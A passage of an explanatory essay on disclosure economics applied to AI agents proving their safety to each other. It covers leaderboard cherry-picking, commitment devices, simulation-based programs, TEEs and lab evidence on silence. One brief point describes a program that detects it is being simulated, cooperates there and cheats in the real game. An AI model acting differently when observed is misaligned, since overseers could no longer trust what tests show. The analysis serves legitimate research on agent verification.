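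Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta should have made clearer that the version of Llama 4 it tested was customized to appeal to human voters. The operators then added a separate entry for the version that the public could download.

Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results privately. If they later release one, its score counts as preliminary until enough new votes come in. Once a test of a public model has begun, Arena won't stop it and publishes the score whatever it is.

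New votes remove the luck because the developer chose its version before anyone cast them. A new safety test would do the same for the manufacturer. If the supplier's agent reports one pass picked from ten and then passes another test that the purchasing agent orders, the chance of safety rises from 51 to 77 percent. Nearly all of the evidence for safety comes from the new test. Arena gets new votes free from visitors to its site, but the manufacturer would have to pay for a new test of each supplier it considers.

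## What if proving safety gives the other agent something to exploit?

A manufacturer worried about cherry-picking could ask for full transcripts of every test the supplier's agent has taken. The supplier might refuse even if its agent did well, because the transcripts contain the few prompts that made the agent leak data, and anyone who reads them can use those prompts. The transcripts may also contain the agent's instructions, including the lowest price it is allowed to accept.

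### A weak point that prevents disclosure

DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate the problem with two countries on the verge of war, adapting a model by Branislav Slantchev and Ahmer Tarar. Country 1 offers to split a territory worth 1, and country 2 either accepts or fights. To use invented numbers, suppose that country 2 wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and that fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. A strong country 2 then expects a payoff of 0.6 from fighting and a weak one 0.2, so each type accepts any offer of at least its expected payoff.

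Country 1 doesn't know which it faces, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.6, country 2 always accepts and country 1 keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak country 2 accepts and leaves it 0.8, while a strong one fights and leaves it 0.2. That averages 0.44, so country 1 makes the low offer and risks war. It does so whenever the chance of a strong opponent is below

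(p_S − p_W) / (p_S − p_W + c₁ + c₂),

where p_S and p_W are the strong and weak armies' chances of winning and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of war. Here that limit is two thirds.

If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing anything else, unraveling would prevent the war. A strong country 2 would lose nothing by letting inspectors in, and country 1 would offer it 0.6. If country 2 stayed silent, country 1 would infer that its army was weak.

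But country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who see the army will see the weak point too. A sneak attack on the right place raises country 1's payoff by 0.1 and lowers country 2's by 0.15. An attack on the wrong place lowers country 1's payoff by 0.2, so it won't attack on a guess. After an inspection, country 1 would attack, leaving a strong country 2 with 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45. That is less than the 0.6 it would get from a war, so it keeps the inspectors out.

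Even if country 1 took silence as proof of weakness, a strong country 2 would still rather fight than disclose. The war wastes 0.2, and both countries would have preferred any split that gave a strong country 2 between 0.6 and 0.8.

An AI agent could be in the same position if it can prove its safety only by sharing its source code or all its neural network's parameters. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, the workshop version of the paper, warns that this could expose exploitable information if the network has no cleanly separated parts. It also cites an example from Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues in which other private information stays hidden because a firm hides a secret technology.

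### Disclosing only to a committed counterpart

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose letting country 2 disclose only if country 1 has already bound itself not to misuse what it learns. Suppose the countries agree that country 2 gets a share equal to its chance of winning and country 1 does not exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1 gets 0.46 on average instead of 0.44.

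To carry out such a deal, each player hands its decisions to a commitment device, which fixes in advance what the player will disclose and do, depending on the other players' devices:

1. The players learn their own types and submit their devices at the same time.
2. Each device checks whether the other one is the agreed device.
3. If it is, the device discloses its player's type and carries out its part of the deal.
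4. If it isn't, the device discloses nothing and carries out a punishment. Here, country 2 would reject every offer, or country 1 would offer nothing.

With three or more players, the players with the agreed device still disclose to each other, because they may need this information to coordinate punishing the player that deviated. They don't disclose to that player. Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose to everyone, but a deviating player can exploit what such a device reveals.

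Step 2 checks which device the other player submitted, not what that device will do. If each device disclosed only after predicting that the other would disclose, the two could wait for each other forever.

A "folk theorem" describes all the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with these devices, a set of payoffs x is an equilibrium outcome if and only if it is feasible and interim individually rational. Let t be the list of all players' types, and let t_j and u_j be player j's type and payoff.

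- **Feasible** means that the players could produce the payoffs by some joint plan μ that depends on their true types: x_j(t_j) = E[u_j(t, μ) | t_j].
- **Interim individually rational** means that each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punish it. For each player j, the others must have a punishment τ such that x_j(t_j) ≥ max E[u_j(t, (a_j, τ)) | t_j] for every type t_j, where the maximum is over j's possible actions a_j.

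If a player submits a different device, the others punish it, and by the second condition it gets no more than it would have from the deal. Conversely, if a player expected less than it could get no matter how the others punished it, it would gain by deviating, so no equilibrium can give it less than that. In the example, war is a sufficient punishment because it gives country 1 an average of 0.36 and country 2 either 0.6 or 0.2, all less than they get from the deal.

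An earlier folk theorem by Françoise Forges also required incentive compatibility, meaning that no type may gain by passing for another. The deal fails this condition, since a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and collect 0.7 instead of 0.3. Forges needed the condition because her players could only report their types, not prove them. With verified disclosure, a weak country 2 can't make the false claim, and if it submits a device that withholds its type, it gets the punishment.

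Dropping the incentive compatibility condition matters in ordinary trade too. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, requiring incentive compatibility can prevent some worthwhile sales. Conditional disclosure makes all worthwhile sales possible in equilibrium.

### Programs that simulate each other

A device that accepts only identical copies of itself is fragile. If two developers implement the same rule in slightly different code, their agents will punish each other, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version that judges a program by its behavior.

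They build on a program by Caspar Oesterheld for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Oesterheld's program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies what that program does against it. Two such programs run nested simulations of each other until one cooperates unconditionally, and then both cooperate.

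DiGiovanni and Clifton's program, εGroundedFairSIRBot, extends this to private information. ("SIR" stands for strategic information revelation.) With two players, it makes two decisions:

- **Whether to disclose.** With probability ε it discloses regardless. Otherwise it simulates the counterpart, and discloses only if the counterpart discloses too and acts as the agreement requires.
- **How to act.** It simulates whether the counterpart discloses, and punishes it if not. If the counterpart does disclose, the program simulates its action and keeps to the deal only if the counterpart does. Occasionally it skips this last check and keeps to the deal anyway.

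Both programs read the same random signal, so copies stop simulating at the same level. The signal doesn't reveal which level they are on, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and cheat in the real game.

Two copies always carry out the deal. A program that cheats can sometimes profit from the unconditional cooperation, but its expected gain is at most

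δ = ū × ((1 − ε)^−2 − 1),

where ū is the highest payoff anyone can get in the game. With ε = 0.01, this is about 2 percent of ū, and with ε = 0.1 it is 23 percent.

A smaller margin requires more computation. The simulations are certain to stop only after the random signal falls below ε at two levels in a row. That takes about 110 levels on average when ε is 0.1 and about 10,000 when ε is 0.01. The number of simulated programs grows exponentially with the number of levels, unless the programs store and reuse results.

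The formula also covers only one encounter, but a secret stays exposed after a single leak. With ε = 0.01, a counterpart that cheats in 100 separate encounters has a 63 percent chance of seeing the private information at least once, which is too high a risk for an agent with a serious weak point to accept.

The shared signal is also required. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a game in which programs of Oesterheld's kind can't sustain a certain outcome with independent random draws, although other simulating programs can.

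### Copies in a sealed box

Programs that read each other's code face the original problem again, because the code may contain the private information. One answer is to build agents in modules, so an agent can show the code for its strategy and hide the rest.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies can read each other's full code but can't act outside the box. They work out what each device would disclose and do, and report only that to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out something the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. The agents don't need a mediator because their own copies make all the decisions.

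The supplier and the manufacturer could use a TEE as the box. The supplier's copy would bring its complete test record. The manufacturer's copy would read it all, including the prompts that caused failures, but only the access decision would leave the box.

### Doubts about conditional disclosure

An agent has to know that the code it inspected is the code that will act. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge this problem but don't solve it. A TEE can attest to the program running inside it, and the manufacturer could tie access to a cryptographic key that only this program holds. That would stop the supplier from giving the access to a different agent, but the supplier may also run other software on other machines, where it could use whatever it learned about the manufacturer.

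Devices from different developers may also be incompatible. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in millions of parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. The simulating program reduces this problem by accepting any counterpart that behaves correctly, but the two sides still have to agree on what counts as correct. In the war example, one developer might write a device that gives a strong country 2 a share of 0.62, and another might write one that requires 0.78. Both countries would do better under either split than in a war, but the two devices would punish each other.

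DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and commitment ability that the theorem assumes. They present it as an ideal standard for agents without a trusted third party, and as a guide to research. How to build the program with machine learning is an open question, though they think neural networks could replace its hard-coded parts. Adrian Hutter has taken this approach with simpler programs of the same family.

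Agents may withhold information that would prevent a conflict because they can't disclose it or have no incentive to. In 2022, Clifton, Sammy Martin and DiGiovanni added that an agent with no incentive to disclose everything may still have one to disclose a part, if it can separate that part from the rest. They also argued that an agent that doesn't disclose even conditionally must be unable to, since agents that can disclose conditionally always have an efficient equilibrium available.

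The last argument is too strong if it means that capable agents will always disclose. Under the theorem, a good equilibrium exists, but agents may settle on a bad one or make incompatible commitments. The same article lists both as separate causes of conflict.

The article also explains why very capable AI systems might lack these abilities when they need them. They might become able to start conflicts before they can inspect each other's workings. They might not have time to redesign themselves to be more transparent while competing with rivals. Some facts about a complex system might be impossible to verify without resource-intensive simulations. Small improvements could make matters worse, because an agent whose commitments are more credible may use them to make more threats.

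### Showing only the safety-relevant part

If country 2 could prove its strength without revealing its weak point, it wouldn't need a conditional device. The workshop paper generalizes this to players who can prove any part of their private information unconditionally and can still make conditional commitments about their actions. These players can sustain a feasible and individually rational payoff if none of them gains by lying about what stays hidden. Country 2 gains nothing by lying about where its weak point is, so partial disclosure is enough.

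The supplier can often prove it is safe without giving the other agent something to exploit. It can reveal a single result from a credential, or use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its score is above the required threshold. Neither reveals the prompts it failed on. This is much simpler than exchanging code, and most AI agents should try it first when dealing with each other.

Disclosure doesn't always work, because a fact that proves an agent's strength can also reveal a weakness. The workshop paper describes a village whose warriors are camped on the mountain above it. Warriors higher up are tougher, and the village can prove anything true about the camp's position, exactly or vaguely. But an enemy can also use the position to decide where to land its paratroopers, and the village wants them to land as far up the mountain as possible. In one equilibrium, villages with weak warriors,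 below 0.38 on a strength scale from 0 to 1, stay silent so that the paratroopers land higher up than their camps. These villages make up 62 percent of the possible cases, and all of them end in a fight that a better agreement could have avoided.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, raise two other problems with proving selected properties. First, the receiver has to know what to ask. A buyer who wants a forklift may see a proof that the item for sale can lift 10,000 pounds, and find after paying that it is an elephant. Second, the proof itself can reveal useful information. During the Second World War, learning that somebody had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped rival programs. A supplier's choice of which safety test results to disclose can similarly help an attacker. If the supplier proves it passed four of the five standard tests,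 the attacker learns which kind of attack to try.

### Agreements that delete what was disclosed

Stephenson and colleagues let the receiver's agent see everything, then make it forget. Their example is an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay before seeing the invention but could use it for free afterward, so the inventor shows nothing. A conventional non-disclosure agreement helps only if the inventor can later detect a breach and prove it in court.

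In an NDAI agreement (the name combines "NDA" with "AI"), the two sides send AI agents into a TEE:

1. The investor gives its agent a maximum budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. Inside the TEE, the inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor at the same moment.
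4. If either declines, or time runs out, the TEE deletes the whole session.

Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the agents split the gain equally, the price is 70, so the inventor gets 70 instead of 40 and the investor gets 30 instead of nothing. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome if the agents are perfectly loyal and the TEE is secure enough. Agents' pricing errors reduce the gains, but the budget limits overpayment and the inventor's agent can reject an offer that is too low.

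The level of security needed depends on the value of the secret, because a TEE provider could break into its own system and steal it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among five providers so that at least three would have to conspire to steal it. They assume that three conspirators would have a 4.4 percent chance of being caught, and that each would lose $7.5 billion if they were. On those figures, stealing pays only if the secret is worth more than about $1 billion. They call their assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and the estimate doesn't cover outside attackers, who have no cloud business to lose.

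Safety evidence would need a stricter version of this design. An investor has to receive the invention if the deal goes through, but the manufacturer never needs the prompts that make the supplier's agent fail. The TEE should therefore delete the test record whether or not there is a deal, and release only the decision. In the war example, a TEE could examine the inspectors' full report, disclose country 2's chance of winning and delete the location of the weak point. Country 1 would then make an acceptable offer out of self-interest, and neither country would need a commitment device.

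Even a yes-or-no decision reveals something about the supplier's score. If the manufacturer could return with a new bar each time, seven answers would reveal an exact whole-number score between 1 and 100. To prevent this, the supplier would have to limit the number of sessions or fix the bar in advance.

The disclosed evidence must also actually be deleted. *Conditional Recall* (2025) treats credible forgetting as a commitment that people can't make but programs might be able to. It notes that a program could keep a hidden copy unless technology prevents it, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the TEE. The agents must also trust that guarantee enough to disclose, and *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) tests whether language models do.

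### When the ability to disclose does harm

In the war example, the option to disclose is useless to country 2 but does it no harm. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give a case in which it leaves a defender much worse off. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. Their payoffs depend on the attacker's choice and the defender's type:

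| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Attacker gets (strong defender) | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets (weak defender) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If the attacker can't tell which defender it faces, it expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. So it makes a minor attack, and the defender gets 2.

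Now suppose the defender has an AI that knows the defender's type, acts in its interest, and can prove the type publicly. A strong defender's AI discloses, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. The attacker then knows that a silent defender is weak and makes a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Unraveling works as expected, but it reveals the weak defender's type to an enemy. With the other payoffs unchanged, the ability to disclose lowers the defender's average payoff whenever a major attack leaves a weak defender with less than 1.

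The defender would be better off if its AI could commit to disclosing nothing before learning whether the defender is strong or weak. Without that commitment, the AI of a strong defender will always have an incentive to disclose that strength. Conditional disclosure doesn't help, because an attacker has no reason to submit a device that commits it not to attack weak defenders.

Public safety attestations could help attackers identify poorly protected AI agents. If every well-protected supplier publishes a signed result, attackers can concentrate on the others. Suppliers could show results only to customers, but an attacker may pose as a customer. Whether disclosure does more harm than good depends on how many readers are customers and how many are attackers, and on how much a targeted attack harms the weakest suppliers.

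Choosing what to make public can avoid some of the harm. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely situations. In two of them, knowing the situation lets the defender win, and in the other two it lets the attacker win. The defender wins half the time whether the AI publishes everything or nothing, but three quarters of the time if the AI publishes only in the two situations that favor the defender. A laboratory that finds flaws in a widely used agent could similarly publish the ones customers can fix and withhold the ones only an attacker could use.

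## Do people treat silence as bad news?

In a laboratory, experimenters can ensure that senders always have evidence, can show it for free and cannot fake it. Whether unraveling follows then depends on whether receivers assume that a silent sender has the worst evidence.

The first experiments seemed to support the theory. In *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989) ran markets where sellers could reveal an item's quality or let buyers bid without knowing it. A model in which buyers "assume the worst" predicted behavior well, though behavior took some time to match it. In *Voluntary Disclosures When Seller Level of Information Is Unknown*, King and Wallin (1991) varied the chance that a seller had no information. Sellers hid a wider range of values as that chance rose from 0 to 10 and then 30 percent, much as Dye's model predicts.

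Ueeda (2001), in *Does manager voluntarily disclose private information?*, reviewed these experiments and found the results less clear than the conclusions drawn from them. Sellers stayed silent about one time in five in the 1989 markets, and in 8 of 34 cases in the 1991 markets where every seller was informed. In a 1996 experiment by Chow and coauthors, sellers stayed silent 42 percent of the time, partly because some buyers kept bidding high when a seller disclosed nothing. Ueeda's own 16 markets came close to full disclosure. All of these sellers faced several competing bidders, and because the highest bid wins, one trusting buyer can make silence profitable.

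### A game with five secret numbers

In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) removed the competition between buyers. In their game, a computer draws a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender either reports the number truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number, in steps of one half. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, and the sender earns more for a higher one. If the number is b and the guess is a, the receiver earns 110 − 20|b − a|^1.4 points and the sender earns 110 − 20(5 − a)^1.4.

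A sender with a 2 earns 17 points by reporting it if the receiver guesses 2. The sender earns 38 points by staying silent if the receiver guesses 2.5, but loses 29 if the receiver guesses 1. Unraveling predicts that receivers will respond to silence by guessing 1, so senders should report every number except perhaps a 1.

The main sessions had 324 participants, mostly undergraduates, who each played 45 rounds with partners drawn at random. Some kept one role throughout, while others drew a new role each round. In one version, participants learned the secret number after every round.

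| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94% | 93% | 96% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 97% | 93% | 95% |
| Average number when the sender was silent | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
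| Average guess when the sender was silent | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Unraveling started with the highest values, as predicted, but stopped at 2. Without feedback, receivers overestimated silent senders' values by about half a point, so senders did slightly better by hiding a 2 than by showing it.

The senders knew this. After the last round, Jin and colleagues asked them what receivers had guessed on average after silence. Senders in the fixed-role sessions answered 2.27, which was almost exactly right, and more than 85 percent of senders' decisions were consistent with the beliefs they stated. Receivers in the same sessions were less accurate. They thought senders with a 2 had reported it only 27 percent of the time, when the true figure was 42 percent, and they also underestimated how often senders reported a 3. They therefore overestimated how often silence meant a middling number.

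So the receiver's skepticism was the condition that failed. Senders behaved much as the theory predicts for senders facing receivers who aren't skeptical enough. Even participants who took both roles, and hid low numbers themselves, were too trusting when another sender was silent.

Low stakes don't explain the error. When Jin and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten for one extra decision, receivers still fell 9 percent short of the best payoff available, compared with 10.5 percent before. Receivers also guessed too high in a version with ten secret numbers, where their average guess after silence was 3.42 and the true average was 2.62. Among a further 212 participants at New York University, Jin and colleagues found an overestimate of 0.45. When 26 of these participants guessed again with no sender's earnings at stake, their guesses rose slightly. The guesses should have fallen if receivers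 had been guessing high out of kindness to senders.

### How a few trusting receivers reward silence

Jin and colleagues also estimated how naive each receiver was, on a scale from holding correct beliefs about silent senders to treating all five numbers as equally likely. Most receivers were close to one end or the other, so it is reasonable to model them as two groups, one skeptical and one trusting.

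Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a share n of receivers treats every silent sender as average, at 0.5. The rest draw the correct inference. A sender doesn't know which kind of receiver it faces. If all senders below a cutoff x stay silent, skeptical receivers value silence at x/2, so silence is worth on average

n × 1/2 + (1 − n) × x/2.

A sender at the cutoff does equally well either way, so this must equal x. Solving for x gives

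x = n / (1 + n).

If a quarter of receivers are trusting, the cutoff is 0.2, and the 20 percent of senders below it stay silent. Skeptical receivers rate the silent senders at 0.1 and trusting receivers rate them at 0.5, so the average rating across all receivers is 0.2.

| Trusting receivers | Senders that stay silent | How much trusting receivers overrate a silent sender |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.48 |
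| 10% | 9% | 0.45 |
| 25% | 20% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 50% | 0.25 |

The proof of full disclosure fails here because trusting receivers' beliefs are not right on average. The concealment harms these receivers rather than untested agents.

Skeptical receivers partly protect trusting ones, because a sender with a score of 0.4 discloses it to everybody in case a receiver is skeptical. That protection disappears if senders can tell the two apart. Suppliers would then disclose any score to skeptical purchasing agents, but those scoring below 0.5 would stay silent with trusting ones. Suppliers can learn which kind of agent they are dealing with from an access policy that lists the attestations it requires and is available to any supplier that asks.

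The model gives a rough estimate of how many people in the experiment were trusting. If every receiver in the fixed-role sessions had guessed either 3 or the true average of 1.73, 40 percent would have had to guess 3 to produce the observed average of 2.24. Some of these people were probably confused and guessing at random, but random guesses also average 3, so senders benefit just as much from silence. In the five-number game, a sender with a 2 does better by hiding it once more than a third of receivers guess 3, provided that other senders hide their 2s as well.

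### When one result is visible and another is missing

A receiver might become more suspicious if the same sender shows one result and withholds another. A purchasing agent faces this when it receives a credential with one result visible and another hidden. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) tested this with 120 students at the University of Maryland. Half played almost the same game as in Jin and colleagues' fixed-role sessions, with one secret number and no feedback. In the other half, each sender had two independent numbers and could show both, one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number separately. Everyone played 50 rounds.

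Senders with two numbers hid less than senders with one. They showed 51 percent of their 2s and 16 percent of their 1s, while senders with one number showed 29 percent and 6 percent. The two groups did not differ significantly on 3s, 4s and 5s. Senders with two numbers showed just one of them in 37 percent of rounds, and in 87 percent of those rounds the hidden number was lower than or equal to the one they showed.

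The senders disclosed more because they expected a message that showed one number and hid the other to look suspicious. On average, they predicted that receivers would guess 1.75 for a hidden number if the other was visible, and 1.97 if both were hidden.

Receivers who saw one number and a blank guessed 2.6 for the blank, when the true average was 1.83. Receivers in the one-number game guessed 2.25 after silence, so those with two numbers were, if anything, more trusting. They also said they expected a hidden number to be about as high whether or not the other one was visible. Even when the visible number was low, they thought the hidden one had a fair chance of being higher. Farina and Leccese conclude that receivers treated the two disclosure decisions as unrelated, although the same person had made both.

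The senders' extra disclosure was therefore a mistake, because they would have done better hiding a 2 than showing it. They kept showing 2s partly because nobody told them what receivers had guessed. Suppliers that negotiate thousands of deals would see how much access they got when they withheld a result, and could learn to withhold more.

The students could see exactly which number was missing and who had hidden it, yet they made much the same error as receivers who had to judge the best balls from a larger pool. A count of missing results therefore helps the purchasing agent only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it.

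### Vague but truthful messages

Senders in these games had to be exact or silent. In the model in *Spin Doctors* (Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann, 2021), senders can also be vague, by disclosing any interval that contains their true type. When some receivers may be naive, a sender does best by giving its true type as the lower end of the interval, which sets it apart from worse types, and leaving the upper end vague.

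For example, a supplier with a score of 0.6 would prove that it scored "at least 0.6". A skeptical purchasing agent reads this as 0.6, but a trusting one might take the middle of the range and read it as 0.8. A zero-knowledge proof that a score exceeds a threshold is this kind of message.

In the laboratory, senders gained by being vague with strategically naive receivers. Requiring exact disclosure prevents this vagueness, but *Spin doctors* found that fewer types of sender then disclose anything, and silence also misleads naive receivers.

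In the two-group model, trusting receivers overrate senders by 0.25 on average if every sender proves only its minimum score and these receivers guess the middle of the remaining range. If senders must either prove their exact score or stay silent, and a quarter of receivers are trusting, that average falls to 0.08, because only the lowest fifth of senders stay silent. Skeptical receivers become slightly less accurate, since they can no longer tell the silent senders apart. A manufacturer that doubts its purchasing agent is skeptical enough should therefore ask for exact scores, or have the agent treat "at least 0.6" as 0.6.

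### Whether experience helps

King and Wallin's 1990 experiment gave an early sign that feedback matters. Sellers offered buyers lottery tickets, each with one of three possible chances of winning. According to Ueeda, sellers disclosed the chance in 96 percent of cases when buyers learned after each trade what had happened, and in 90 percent when they didn't.

In Jin and colleagues' experiment, receivers who got feedback almost stopped overestimating the numbers that senders withheld. In the first 15 rounds, they guessed an average of 2.19 after silence, when the true average was 1.90. In the last 15, they guessed 1.50 and the true average was 1.46, and senders had moved toward disclosing everything except a 1. Without feedback, receivers in fixed roles still guessed 2.18 in the last 15 rounds, when the true average was 1.59. Those who changed roles guessed 2.09, when the true average was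 1.67.

Participants in the feedback sessions learned from few examples. On average, each met a silent sender only seven or eight times. Those who found out they had guessed too high usually guessed lower the next time a sender was silent.

Statistics about everyone's behavior had no such effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed participants in the changing-role sessions how often senders had reported and withheld each number. Participants could use these figures to work out the average number that senders withheld. In five further rounds, their guesses after silence did not fall and, if anything, rose.

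Receivers can therefore learn to treat silence as bad news when they quickly find out the truth about each silent sender they have judged. A purchasing agent rarely gets such feedback. If it refuses a silent supplier, it never learns whether the supplier was safe. If it grants access and the supplier's agent leaks the drawings, the manufacturer may find out months later or not at all, and may not be able to trace the leak to that supplier. The purchasing agent's operator could write a rule into the access policy to treat silence as bad news instead of waiting for the agent to learn this, though a language model may not apply the rule consistently. The operator could also pay a laboratory to test a few silent suppliers and compare each result with the agent's estimate.

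## Has optional disclosure worked in product markets?

Sellers of food, health insurance and houses have often had cheap, credible evidence about quality and could choose whether to disclose it. In most of the markets economists have studied, the sellers with the best evidence disclosed it but many others didn't, so unraveling was only partial.

Optional disclosure can stop for several reasons. Buyers may trust silent sellers too much, as receivers did in the laboratory. Disclosure may cost something, or sellers may prefer not to compete on quality. Strong sellers may stay silent to look confident, and some sellers misjudge how buyers will interpret silence.

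A law that makes every seller disclose can help show whether some had stayed silent because buyers were too trusting or for other reasons. Buyers who reason correctly overrate some silent sellers and underrate others, but judge the group correctly on average. Once the law takes effect, the worst of these sellers lose sales and the best gain. If buyers were too trusting, the formerly silent sellers lose sales as a group.

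### Salad dressing and restaurant kitchens

Before a US law made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, makers of salad dressing could choose whether to include them. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, compared labels and supermarket sales before and after the change. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones had none. The unlabeled dressings still differed widely in fat content, so shoppers couldn't tell a moderately fatty one from a very fatty one. After the law took effect, sales of the fattiest dressings fell significantly.

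So unraveling separated the low-fat dressings from the rest and went little further. The fall in sales doesn't prove that shoppers had been naive, because the fattiest dressings would also have lost sales if shoppers had correctly assumed that each unlabeled dressing was average for the unlabeled group. But labels cost little, so if shoppers had been suspicious of unlabeled dressings, only the very fattiest should have stayed unlabeled. Either shoppers weren't suspicious enough of a missing label, or too few thought about fat until they saw the figure.

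Restaurant hygiene cards in Los Angeles County offer a closer look at how buyers interpret nondisclosure. The county introduced the cards in January 1998, two months after a television report used hidden cameras to show dirty restaurant kitchens. After each inspection, the restaurant received a card showing an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for a score in the 80s, a C for one in the 70s, or the score itself if it was lower. Each city in the county decided whether its restaurants had to display the card. Many cities took months to require it, and until they did, display was optional.

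Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this difference to compare compulsory with optional display. They combined inspection scores with sales-tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. The table gives the changes they attribute to the cards.

| | Display compulsory | Display optional |
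|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | +4.4 points | +3.3 points |
| Revenue with an A | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Revenue with a B | +0.7% | not significantly different from an A |
| Revenue with a C | −1% | not significantly different from an A |

Where restaurants had to display their grade cards, customers rewarded an A but barely rewarded a B. Where display was optional, Jin and Leslie could not detect a difference in how customers responded to the grades. They suggest that customers misunderstood the rules because news reports had stressed that restaurants had to display their cards. Customers would then have taken a missing card to mean that no inspector had come yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card and pass as uninspected.

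As in Dye's model, restaurants with poor grades could pass as ones that had not yet received a card, but customers overestimated how many were still waiting. In the last quarter of 1998, only about 4 percent of restaurants at any time were waiting for their first card, so most restaurants without one in the window had chosen not to show it. The revenue figures therefore favor the explanation that buyers were too trusting, because they underestimated how many restaurants had cards. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake if its operator last updated its estimate of how many agents had been tested when few laboratories offered a test.

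Publishing statistics might correct such a belief, but the evidence is mixed. Jin, Luca and Martin reported in a VoxEU column on an earlier version of their laboratory experiment that receivers guessed better once they knew how often senders had disclosed each number. In the 2021 version, receivers did not guess better with this information.

Inspection scores rose nearly as much under optional display as under compulsory display. Jin and Leslie don't treat this as strong evidence for or against unraveling, because by the end of 1998, 80 percent of the restaurants were in cities that had made display compulsory, and the others had reason to expect the same and clean up in advance. Some of the improvement also came from lenient scoring. After the cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was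 a point or two short of an A. A laboratory that signs safety results for paying customers would be similarly tempted to raise results that fell just short of any published pass mark.

In the study's best-known result, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, and optional ones by 13 percent. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) repeated the analysis with more data and better methods, and did not support the 20 percent estimate. One problem was that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before the cards were introduced, which made the later figures look like an improvement. Jin and Leslie's revenue results don't rely on the hospital data.

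### Health plans that stopped publishing their scores

Health maintenance organizations (HMOs) are insurers that pay for care only from their own network of doctors and hospitals. In the 1990s, Americans widely criticized them for poor service. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), an independent non-profit, offered HMOs two main ways to prove their quality. An HMO could apply for accreditation, which cost $10,000 plus $20,000 to $90,000 in preparation. It could also release standardized scores, such as the share of women it had screened for breast cancer. NCQA charged no fee to take part in the scoring.

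Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, followed HMOs across the United States from 1991 to 1998. By 1998, 36 percent had applied for accreditation, and only about 30 percent released their scores in a typical year. Larger plans took part more often, so the plans that had applied for accreditation covered 69 percent of all members. The fee for accreditation cannot be the main obstacle, because fewer plans released their scores even though doing so had no fee, although collecting the scores took work.

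Unexpectedly, an HMO was 10 percent less likely to apply for accreditation at any given time for each additional rival it faced. Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one applicant, and had their first one earlier, but were less likely to have every plan apply. Jin attributes this to plans using disclosure to set themselves apart. Once some plans in a county have proved their quality, another may do better by attracting different customers than by competing on the same measure.

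The same could happen among suppliers. If the manufacturer invited more of them to bid, it would be more likely to get at least one with a safety attestation, but a smaller share of the bidders might provide one. Jin calls the result a correlation, since plans that disclose may also have chosen to expand into areas with few rivals.

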